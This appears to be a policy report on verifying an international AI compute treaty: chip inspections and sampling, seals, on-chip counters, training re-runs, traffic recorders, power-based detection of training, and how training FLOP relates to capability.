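A diversion would have to include at least three servers to exceed the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s. To have a good chance of catching a diversion of three servers, inspectors would have to open 63% of the servers at the site. If each server took half an hour to open and check, ten teams would need about 50 working days, compared with two days for the 295 servers in the second row.

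The table assumes that the host empties whole servers. If it took one chip from each of 1,000 servers instead, 8% of the servers would be missing a chip, and inspectors who checked all eight chips in each server they opened would need to open only 36. A careful cheater would therefore take all the chips from fewer servers.

Inspectors could also open fewer servers on each visit and come back more often. If 1% of servers were false, opening 30 a month would give inspectors a 26% chance of finding one on the first visit and a 97% chance within a year. But 1,000 missing H100s running at 40% utilization could reach the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, so inspectors would probably find out too late.

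These numbers depend on inspectors being free to choose any server without telling the host in advance. If they sent the host a list of 299 servers the day before, on average only three would be false, and the host could make those pass by borrowing 24 real chips from elsewhere in the building. If the host kept one hall with 5% of the servers off limits, it could put all the false ones there, and inspectors would find nothing even if they opened every other server.

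Inspectors should therefore choose which servers to check only after they arrive, with every hall open to them. They could choose by rolling dice in front of the host, which would also reassure the host that they weren't seeking out the most interesting machines. They must be able to recognize a false server when they open one. If they recognized only half of the false servers they opened, they would need 598 checks instead of 299.

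### Keeping the count valid between visits

The count could be out of date the next day if the host moves chips after the inspectors leave. Seals and cameras reduce this problem. A seal is a tag across a server's case that nobody can remove without visible damage. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 cameras at nuclear facilities, according to figures quoted in the draft treaty.

Seals would make small diversions much easier to find. Checking a seal might take ten seconds instead of half an hour, so one inspector could check all 12,500 servers in about 35 hours instead of taking a sample. This would work only if inspectors had verified each server's contents before sealing it, ideally when the owner installed it.

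Repairs would make seals harder to use. If 5% of the servers needed opening each year, technicians would break about twelve seals a week, and an inspector or a camera would have to watch each repair. Under the draft treaty, a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Without such a rule, the host could remove 5,000 chips a year from the register by writing off all the chips in those servers.

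Scher and Thiergart propose pointing cameras at the chips to show whether anyone removes, adds or alters them. They expect inspectors would want to install their own cameras instead of relying on the host's. They also suggest joint monitoring of the entrances, where guards would have to search people as well as vehicles. The draft treaty would require 14 days' notice and advance approval for moving chips.

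Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary serial numbers are not secure against a determined cheater, who could put a missing chip's number on a different chip. Stronger identification could use a secret key inside the chip, or tiny manufacturing differences that are very hard to copy. They estimate that developing such identification would take one to three years. A host that designed the chips might be able to copy their keys, so tags attached by inspectors would probably be safer.

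### From the count to the other quantities

If inspectors opened 299 random servers and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the servers were false. That is far more precise than the satellite estimate for Huawei's data center in Horinger. Much of the uncertainty in that estimate comes from not knowing which chips are inside or how full the racks are, and inspectors could find out both in a few days.

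| Quantity | What inspectors would do | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | count servers and open a random sample | a few false servers, or a hidden room |
| Chip type | compare sampled chips with reference chips | a new model made to look like an old one |
| Die area | measure one chip of each type | extra layers of silicon underneath |
| Memory | count the stacks and test how much data they hold | capacity that the firmware hides |
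| Peak speed | use known specifications or take a chip apart | false specifications for a new chip |
| IT power | add up the chips' ratings or read a meter | changes in power with the workload |
| Training FLOP | cannot be found by counting | how the owner used the chips |

Once inspectors know the chip type, they can multiply its specifications by the number of chips to get the site's total die area, memory and peak speed. The type is easy to confirm for an Nvidia chip that anyone can buy and test. For a new Chinese chip that only the government uses, the published specifications might be false. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing such a chip with known ones as a rough check. For a more precise check, they suggest removing the chip's layers one at a time and scanning them under a microscope to work out how many operations it can do per clock cycle. Inspectors would also need to measure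 the clock speed to calculate the chip's peak speed.

A speed test inside the data center would be easier to arrange but less reliable. The host's firmware could slow the chip down during the test, so the result would be only a lower bound on the chip's speed. Inspectors would therefore want to take a few chips to a laboratory, which the host would probably resist if the design was secret.

Scher and Thiergart propose checking the count by comparing a site's actual power draw with what the declared chips should need. This could reveal a large number of undeclared chips, but 1,000 extra H100s would add only 1% to the power draw of a site with 100,000, and normal changes in workload could hide that. They note that the comparison is also harder at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI and ordinary chips.

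### Why the count does not show use

Inspectors who open a server can confirm that it holds eight H100s, but they learn nothing about what those chips calculated.

Physical checks can still rule out some uses, most simply by confirming that a chip is switched off. The draft treaty would require owners to power down any AI hardware whose use inspectors couldn't verify, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off.

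The wiring can also limit what chips can do. With current methods, large training runs need much faster connections between chips than answering questions in text does. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. But the restriction would block some permitted work, such as generating video, and training methods that need less communication could get around it. To learn more about what the chips are doing, verifiers would have to measure the workloads themselves.

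### How much the proposals rely on inspectors

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin counting chips within a year, whereas secure chips that report their own location are at least two years away. The draft treaty, which Scher helped write, would go further, with continuous monitoring at declared sites, at first by inspectors with ongoing physical access to the chips. Its drafters point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

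Baker and colleagues seem more skeptical. They list cameras, design checks and inspections of suspected sites only as supplements to other methods, because each is either too narrow or too easy to get around. But one of their main methods also requires inspections, to check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from the factory until their destruction. They mostly doubt that inspectors could find hidden clusters without other evidence of where to look.

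Harack and colleagues deliberately assume a difficult case, in which states can train a large model across many small data centers and a treaty may have to cover secret military and intelligence work. Inspectors would then have far more sites to visit and would be unwelcome at some of them. The scheme they highlight would install verification hardware in data centers and use a jointly checked data center to test private information without revealing it.

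### Challenge inspections

Regular visits cover declared sites, and the draft treaty provides challenge inspections for suspected undeclared ones. A state could request a challenge inspection if it had credible information. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours of approval, and during that time officials from another state could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the requesting state would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

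The searches would make it hard to drive servers away before the inspectors arrived, but the host could erase the servers' data in much less than 24 hours. A challenge inspection could therefore show that a secret cluster existed, but perhaps not what it had been used for.

With a limit of 20 visits a year, states would need good evidence before requesting one. Inspectors would need 500 years at that rate to visit the 10,000 buildings that the computer program in the earlier example wrongly flagged as data centers.

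A bigger weakness is that every member of the treaty's Executive Council would have to agree to each challenge inspection. The first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Baker and colleagues note that other states could presume that a country refusing to cooperate was breaking the rules, as happens in nuclear verification. But a country that was following the rules might also refuse, to protect unrelated military secrets at the site.

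*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) proposes continuously collecting data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and sending inspectors when the data show an anomaly or a state asks for a visit. The largest sites would also get routine visits. Some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because states have tended not to request one when the suspect had a powerful ally.

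Automatic triggers for inspections would have to be very accurate. If a system checked 1,000 sites once a day and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would cause about one unnecessary inspection every day. Limiting these to 20 a year would require no more than about one false alarm in every 18,000 checks. The triggers would also depend partly on data that the host supplies, and would be least useful for a hidden site that appears in none of it.

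Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and, on that basis, recommend a new international inspectorate. In their data, treaties between two states used inspectors from those states 95% of the time. For an agreement between only the United States and China, the usual arrangement would therefore be for each to inspect the other. An international body would make more sense if many countries joined, because they could not easily all inspect one another.

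### How many inspectors it would take

The OPCW, which enforces the ban on chemical weapons, has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. An AI treaty might need many more. Two resident inspectors at every data center above 10 megawatts would require 670 to 2,650 people, based on the 2023 estimate given earlier of 335 to 1,325 such centers worldwide. At the $80,000 to $130,000 a year typical of nuclear and chemical inspectors, their salaries would total $54 million to $345 million a year.

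This is a rough guide. Many of those data centers have few or no AI chips, but keeping someone on duty around the clock would take several times as many people. Even so, the cost would be small compared with the cost of the hardware. At $25,000 each, the 100,000 H100s at a single site would cost $2.5 billion.

Recruiting inspectors could be harder than funding their posts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year. Competing with those salaries would be a serious problem if inspectors had to judge what a company's software was doing, but much less of one if they only had to count servers and check seals, which trained technicians could do.

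### What the host could object to

Companies would worry about their trade secrets, because inspectors walking through a data center could learn how its owner arranges the network and cooling, or see an unreleased chip. The same worry led American drug companies in the 1990s to lobby against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The paper suggests limiting visits to randomly chosen chips or racks, to check whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment.

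The usual proposal for protecting the host's secrets is managed access, a practice from chemical weapons inspections. The host may cover sensitive equipment or switch off screens if it can show another way that it is hiding nothing forbidden. Its staff would accompany the inspectors everywhere and could open the servers for them. Inspectors would bring only tools that both sides had approved, and the host could take any photographs needed. These measures can protect a network design, but they can't hide the number of chips, which the inspectors are there to count.

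Escorts and approved tools would also help prevent sabotage, such as an inspector damaging a server or attaching a device that could disable it later. The host could take apart some of the cameras and other equipment that stay in the building to check them, as with treaty-installed meters. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host could also restrict what these devices transmit.

Military sites are harder to accommodate. The draft treaty would let sensitive facilities have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Its drafters accept that unequal rules might seem unfair. A host could also abuse the exception by calling a large AI cluster a military site. One remedy would be to cap the number of AI chips at such sites. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive places where possible, so that inspectors have less reason to enter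 them.

The host might also fear that the register would help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and that states could protect data centers through deterrence and physical shielding. Satellites can already find most of the largest sites, so the register would mainly add smaller sites and details of what the sites contained.

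But the draft treaty gives hosts a specific reason for this fear. It would allow states to sabotage or even bomb data centers, as a last resort, to stop a country from developing superintelligence. Its drafters consider it an advantage that chips gathered into fewer places would be easier to disable. A host could reduce the risk by letting inspectors consult detailed floor plans only on site, but it would still have to reveal where the chips were.

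## Measuring training FLOP with on-chip counters and outside checks

Inspectors can count the chips in a data center, but training FLOP depends on what the chips did, so a verifier needs a record of their activity. AI chips already record their activity because owners want to know when a chip is idle or overheating. But the owner controls that record, so researchers have also looked for ways to check a chip's activity from outside the chip.

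### What the chips already record

Nvidia's chips have provided readings of their own condition for about a decade. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine of these readings once a second. The readings cover power, temperature, two clock speeds, memory in use, how busy the processor and memory are, and how much data moves in and out of the chip. Collecting them did not measurably slow the chips.

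None of the nine is a count of operations. The closest is GPU utilization, which is the share of time the chip is running any program, so a chip that spends most of its time waiting for memory can show 100%. Developers have reported using from 21% to about 65% of peak speed in training, so two clusters that were both busy all day could differ threefold in FLOP.

Another reading, tensor-core activity, is more useful. Tensor cores are the parts of the chip that multiply matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in AI. With this reading, a verifier could estimate

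FLOP = tensor-core activity × peak FLOP/s at the current clock speed × seconds

for each chip and add up the results. If an H100's tensor cores were active half the time for an hour, at 90% of full clock speed, the chip did at most

0.50 × 0.90 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

on 16-bit numbers. The result would double for 8-bit numbers, so the verifier also needs to know the number format. Nvidia's profiling software can give more detail, but Rahman and Tajdari cite a study in which it made programs take 13 to 54 times as long. Nobody could leave it on during a large training run.

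### From many chips to one training run

A limit on training FLOP usually applies to a single model, while a counter records everything its chip does. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s does 3.1 × 10²⁶ in 90 days. The counters would show the same total whether the developer broke the limit by putting all of it into one model or complied by splitting it equally among four, at about 7.7 × 10²⁵ each.

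A developer could also divide one run between several sites or cloud companies, so that each handled only a part below the limit. To add up the parts, the verifier needs to know which job each chip was running and when. That information normally comes from the owner's scheduling software. Network traffic could be used to check it, because chips training the same model constantly exchange results.

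The verifier would then have to adjust the count to fit the legal definition. The European Commission's definition, for example, excludes repeated calculations. Training has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to improve them and takes about twice as much arithmetic. If the chips repeat every forward pass, they do about four units of arithmetic instead of three, and the counters overstate the official total by about a third. Work that does count, such as making synthetic data, may have happened on other chips months earlier, so the verifier would need the developer's records even if the counters were perfect.

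### Why a rival would doubt the counters

The owner controls the software that reads the counters, so it could invent readings, or replay old ones from permitted work while the chip did something else, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*.

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a trustworthy system would need:

- The monitoring program must get the readings by a route that the owner's software can't alter.
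- The chip must sign each reading with a secret key built into the hardware. The signature should also cover a fresh random number from the verifier, so that the owner can't reuse old readings.
- The chip must check at startup that nobody has replaced the monitoring program.

Some AI chips already have related security features, such as a check on their startup software. These features can protect a cloud company from its customers, or customers from the cloud company. Verifying a treaty between rival states is harder, because the chip's designer may side with the party being inspected. A valid signature shows that a certain key signed a reading and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the reading was true.

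An American verifier at a Chinese site would have to rely on counters that Huawei designed and keys that Huawei put into the chips. The Chinese government could order the company to make some chips undercount. A Chinese verifier at an American site would have the same worry about Nvidia and the US government. Either verifier could refuse to rely on the counters without evidence of tampering.

Nvidia chips in China are a partial exception. The United States might trust their counters more than those on Huawei chips, but China might fear that the Nvidia chips were secretly sending more than the agreed readings. In any case, Nvidia's share of the chips sold in China is falling.

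Taking a chip apart may not reveal tampering. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites research showing that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding parts or changing its layout, which makes the sabotage very hard to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust. According to Cankaya, they have succeeded only with extremely simple devices, whereas an AI chip has billions of transistors.

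Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually give the smallest margin of error of any method, but only after engineers solve several open problems, such as how to check that a finished chip matches its published design.

### Weight snapshots and training logs

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed an influential alternative to counting operations. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights in its memory, and the developer would log every training run. Inspectors would later collect snapshots from a sample of chips and ask the developer to show which run each one came from. They could then check the log and work out how much computing the run had used.

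Such a sample would be likely to include chips from a large hidden run. If the run used 1,000 chips and inspectors chose 1% of all chips at random, the chance of missing all of them would be about 1 in 23,000. The check still depends on accurate snapshots, and Shavit relied on the chip's built-in software to save them, so the plan has the same trust problem as the counters. Later researchers have kept the idea of checking a sample of the log but looked for evidence that doesn't come from the chip under inspection.

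### Re-running a sample of the work

A verifier can check a training log by repeating a short stretch of the training and comparing the results. If the repeat begins from a known starting point and uses the same data in the same order, it should give nearly the same result each time. Repeating the whole run would be far too expensive. It would also be inconclusive because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two genuine runs with different random starting points produce different, equally valid models.

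The remaining differences come from rounding. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so *OVIG* (2026) allows for small mismatches between machines that correctly run the same computation. A cheater could exploit a tolerance like this by making small changes that pass each check but add up over many steps.

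In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) removed the tolerance by forcing the training software to add numbers in a fixed order. They tested this on fine-tuning, in which a developer gives a finished model a little extra training. The company saves the full training state every few steps and commits to its records by sending the auditor a hash. This is a short code calculated from the records, and it changes if anyone alters them. The auditor chooses random steps to repeat only after receiving the hash.

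In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 repeated steps matched exactly. In another test, the researchers planted three violations in a run of 100 steps, and the auditor chose ten steps at random to check. The eighth step it checked had a false record, so the run failed the audit. Checking took 145 seconds, and training took 363 seconds.

Small samples often miss rare violations. If an auditor checks 10 steps in a run of 200, the chance of choosing at least one of ten bad steps is 41%, but the chance of choosing a single bad one is only 5%. As with opening servers, the number of checks needed depends on the share of steps that are false, so for the same share, the auditor would need to check a much smaller fraction of a run with a million steps.

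The fixed order of addition made training a 7-billion-parameter model take 13% to 50% longer, depending on the length of the text. At a site with 100,000 chips, that would be equivalent to losing about 12,000 to 33,000 of them. The slowdown may be smaller for the largest developers, which have their own reasons to want repeatable training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports very little slowdown from the software it wrote to make results repeatable for its V4 models.

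For a FLOP limit, re-running can confirm that the declared steps are real. The verifier can count the operations in a typical step and multiply by the number of steps. It must also check that the run began with random weights rather than a partly trained model from an earlier, undeclared run. But Xia and colleagues warn that passing the audit doesn't establish how much computing the company used. A company that secretly trained a second model on other chips would also pass.

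### Whose machine should repeat the work?

In Xia and colleagues' tests, the auditor needed matching hardware and software. An American verifier would then need Huawei chips to check a Chinese developer, and would have to trust the chips to compute correctly.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found a way around this for inference, the work of running a finished model. A program on an ordinary processor reproduced every rounding step of four types of Nvidia GPU, and its results for a small language model matched theirs to the last digit. The developer didn't have to slow anything down, only to record details such as the chip type, the software versions and how many requests the chips handled at once. These details affect the rounding, so a false record would often produce a mismatch.

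Cankaya calculates that checking 3,200 randomly chosen responses would give a 96% chance of catching a developer that misreported 0.1% of its responses. For responses of typical length, checking that many a day would take roughly 30 server processors, or more if the imitation is slow. The tests covered only Nvidia chips, and someone would have to study Huawei's in similar detail. They did not cover training, in which some common software adds numbers in an order that changes from run to run.

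The developer will not want a foreign verifier to see its model or its customers' data. Cankaya's *System Overview* proposes an isolated room inside the host's data center with three computers, one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each would repeat the same sample of work, and a result would leave the room only if all three agreed. If the verifier had to use a fast chip it didn't trust, its own simple device would give the chip the inputs and compare the output with the developer's claimed answer. The device would hide that answer from the chip, so the chip could pass only by doing the calculation.

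Zero-knowledge proofs, the cryptographic proofs mentioned earlier, might eventually replace the room, but they are still slow. According to Cankaya, one system took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. Running the pass itself would take the same chip about half a second at 40% utilization.

### Recording the traffic

Re-running can test only the work that a developer declares. To find undeclared work, a verifier could record everything that enters or leaves the data center and ask the developer to account for it.

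Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper published by the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, describe a device for this. It would work in four steps:

1. The device intercepts all traffic between the data center and the outside world. It overwrites unused parts of each message and sends messages on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can hide information in them.
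2. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends only these to the verifier. The host stores the contents.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the host must supply the matching data to a protected facility.
4. Computers there check that the data match the hashes and re-run the work that supposedly produced them.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Glass splitters, which are simple enough to inspect, copy the light in the cables so each side can see what the other's equipment sends. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

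So far this is a design, which the researchers have simulated in software at about 39 megabits per second. A typical data center link carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. Banks and military networks already use faster devices for parts of the job, and the researchers think a few engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

The design would make it hard to take the results of secret work out of the building, but it would not prevent the work. Other routes out, such as radio signals, would need separate protection. The largest weakness Cankaya and colleagues report is that a host could hide data in the small random variations of an AI model's answers. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact re-running would close most of this gap, so the two methods depend on each other.

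Traffic at the building's entrance also reveals little about training FLOP, because a training run can go on for months inside with little data entering or leaving. Recorders on the cables between chips could follow the run and show which chips worked together, but those cables carry far more data than the entrance does. Cankaya's *System Overview* suggests recording only random samples from them. It would begin with inference, for which the recorders could surround groups of a few hundred chips. It too is a working draft, and Cankaya asks readers to point out its mistakes.

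### Telling training from other work by its power use

A verifier may also recognize training without seeing any data. The backward pass and weight updates happen only in training, and they change how much power a chip draws from moment to moment. The site-level meters described earlier might detect this pattern for a whole data center. Several researchers have looked for it in single chips.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded the chips' own readings during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining, and the readings were used to teach a program to recognize training. It classified runs correctly 98.2% of the time, but wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work as training. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips doing only inference would produce about 3,000 false alarms at any moment.

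They also disguised training in 20 ways and tested the program on each disguise after training it on the others. It detected an average of 95% of the disguised training, excluding disguises designed with knowledge of the program. The hardest of these excluded disguises reduced detection to 43%. Training spread over several GPUs was easier to spot, with at least 99.6% detected, which is encouraging because large runs use thousands of GPUs. All these results assume the readings are genuine.

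Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that assumption by clamping their own sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of other work. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. It detected at least 99% of training under three of four unfamiliar disguises. Under the fourth it detected 48% to 88%, and an extra test for the weight update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

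Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a program that learned the electrical pattern of the declared work, rather than that of training, and raised an alarm at anything else. The verifier therefore didn't have to anticipate every way of disguising training. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

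At that rate, a large site with a sensor on each of 100,000 chips would still produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, which is too many. The verifier could ignore alarms unless many chips raised them together, as they should in a large training run, but nobody has tested this. Kimpson also used a very small model and a host that did not adapt its disguises to the detector. The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work at the start. If the verifier leaves out some of that work, constant alarms show that something is wrong, but if the host corrupts the recording, the detector can miss training without any sign of trouble.

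Power sensors have drawbacks for both sides. The verifier needs access to the servers and probably a permanent presence to guard the sensors. The host risks revealing its secrets, because researchers have used similar signals to work out the structure of AI models.

Even a perfect detector would measure hours of training rather than FLOP, but the verifier could multiply those hours by the chips' peak speed to get an upper limit on FLOP. If 100,000 H100s spent 9 of 90 days training, that training used at most 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 16-bit precision.

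### What exists so far

| Method | Tested | Not yet shown |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip readings | recognizing training on nine types of Nvidia GPU | readings that a rival state could trust |
| Re-running training | fine-tuning of models with up to 14 billion parameters | checks on a run using thousands of chips |
| Re-running inference | exact results for four types of Nvidia GPU | an audit room that protects both sides' secrets |
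| Recording traffic | a slow software simulation | a working device at full speed |
| Power sensors on chips | one H200 at a time | sensors across a working data center |

Most of the tests used one GPU or a single server, and the researchers invented the disguises themselves. Publicly funded computing centers could help by publishing labeled readings from their own large training runs, since private developers have little reason to share theirs. A treaty would also need a procedure for handling failed checks, which could result from cheating, a software bug or a faulty chip. Without one, a host could always blame a malfunction and would have less to fear from getting caught.

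### Is a FLOP total worth having?

Cankaya argues in the *System Overview* that verifying total training FLOP, even perfectly, would not be enough to enforce the rules governments might want. These include allowing only registered models, keeping an AI system's reasoning readable and banning certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns. Knowing the total provides almost no evidence of whether a developer followed these rules. Two models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can behave very differently, and someone can misuse an approved model without training anything. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that can identify each piece of work a data center does.

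The objection is convincing for rules of that kind. It is weaker against a limit on the size of training runs, because that rule applies to the total itself. The compute accounting described earlier can also use totals to limit how much a host could be hiding. Cankaya's own design includes a similar check as a supporting measure.

That limit is tighter if the verifier knows more precisely what the chips could achieve in practice. At peak speed, 100,000 H100s could do 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If the host declared 3.1 × 10²⁶, it could have hidden up to 4.6 × 10²⁶. But if the verifier could show that this kind of work never exceeds 45% of peak, the host could have hidden at most about 3.8 × 10²⁵. Baker and colleagues list estimating that practical maximum as an unsolved research problem.

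A remainder of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would rule out a secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at that site during those 90 days, but not one of 10²⁵. Knowing that remainder would do little to enforce a ban on particular uses, because it is enough for a model with 100 billion active parameters to process about 190 trillion tokens, at about two operations per active parameter for each token.

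## How well training FLOP predicts model capability

A treaty would limit training FLOP in order to limit what AI models can do, so even a perfect count of operations is useful only if training FLOP is closely related to capability. The relationship is close when one developer trains models of different sizes by the same method, but much looser across developers and years.

### Scaling laws

Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text. Researchers measure the error, or loss, as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that always gave the actual next token a probability of one-quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, e^loss, which is 4 in this example. Lower is better for both. Pretraining, the first stage of training, reduces the loss on a very large body of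 text.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls smoothly as compute grows. In their fit, ten times as much compute reduces loss by about 11%. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then worked out how to divide compute between a bigger model and more text. With N parameters and D training tokens, they found

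loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28,

where 1.69 is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data became.

DeepMind trained Gopher and its successor Chinchilla with similar amounts of compute, 5.0 × 10²³ and 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad multiple-choice exam and Gopher scored 60%. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94.

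Scaling laws predict loss, but nobody has a comparable law for predicting what a model with a given loss can do. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's measured losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Years earlier, an analyst could have extended the loss curve to 0.76, but this would not have shown that a model at that loss would produce such results.

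### Scores for broad ability

The most useful public measure of general ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The method comes from school testing, where examiners estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

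Each model gets one ability value, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The points have meaning only on that scale, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130.

Epoch AI says that general ability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date. Single benchmarks give a better idea of the size of the effect. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* finds that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP barely beat guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Above that, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points to accuracy. The gain is about 17 points on a set of competition mathematics problems, but the results are much more scattered.

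Average performance across many tasks is easier to predict from training compute than any one skill. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) used 11 model families spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Its predictions for models with ten times as much compute as those in the fit were typically off by 6 percentage points for a combined score and 18 for individual tasks. A government worried about one skill, such as breaking into computer networks, would face an error closer to 18 points. After these models were built, developers began training models to reason at length, which further weakened the link between training compute and capability.

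### All years, one year or only the frontier

The correlation between FLOP and ability depends heavily on which models are in the sample.

Training FLOP correlates strongly with capability in a sample that covers many years, partly because training methods improved while compute grew. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. If better methods also tripled the value of each operation every year, progress would be equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.3 each year. A line fitted to all the models would attribute all of that progress to the 4.1-fold growth in FLOP, and so would overstate the effect of a tenfold increase in FLOP by a factor of about 1.8.

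Comparing models of the same year removes most of this bias. Compute still separates small models from large ones, but developers differ in how much capability they get from it. In December 2024 Microsoft released Phi-4 and Meta released Llama 3.3. Based on the published parameter and token counts, training took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP for Phi-4 and about 6.3 × 10²⁴ for Llama 3.3, more than seven times as much. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* lists GPQA scores of 56% for Phi-4 and 49% for Llama 3.3.

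Among only the most advanced models, compute varies so little that other differences can hide its effect. If each tenfold increase in FLOP adds b points, s is the spread of FLOP in powers of ten, and everything else adds a spread of e points, the correlation is

r = bs ÷ √((bs)² + e²).

The table uses Denain's 12 points for b and an assumed 10 points for e. Its last column is based on the assumption that analysts' FLOP estimates are within a factor of three of the true value 90% of the time.

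| Sample | Typical spread in FLOP | Correlation | Correlation with estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of all sizes | a factor of 10 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Frontier models only | a factor of 1.8 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

FLOP has exactly the same effect on ability in both rows. A weak correlation among frontier models is therefore poor evidence that compute no longer affects ability. A strong correlation among all models is also little help in identifying the best frontier model.

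The last column matters because most figures for frontier models are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI's staff acknowledge they have much less FLOP data for closed models, especially recent ones. The errors may also be systematic. An analyst who assumes that a strong model must have used a lot of compute will overstate the correlation between compute and capability. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude models.

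### What a fixed cap would be worth later

Because training methods keep improving, a fixed cap on training FLOP allows more capable models every year. If efficiency triples each year, as in the earlier estimate, 10²⁶ FLOP will be equivalent to 3 × 10²⁶ of today's FLOP after one year and 9 × 10²⁶ after two.

The true rate is quite uncertain. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is what their estimates imply for a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP:

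| Compute needed halves every | Efficiency gain per year | Worth of the cap after two years | Cap that would hold ability steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8× | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 8.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 months | 5.3× | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |

Negotiators who wanted to hold model capability steady would have to lower the cap by a factor of between 3 and 28 within two years, without knowing the exact factor. Algorithmic progress might slow under a cap, however. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) traces much of the past gain to changes that help large models far more than small ones, so developers who could not make their models larger would miss some of the benefit. McCandlish, by contrast, expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

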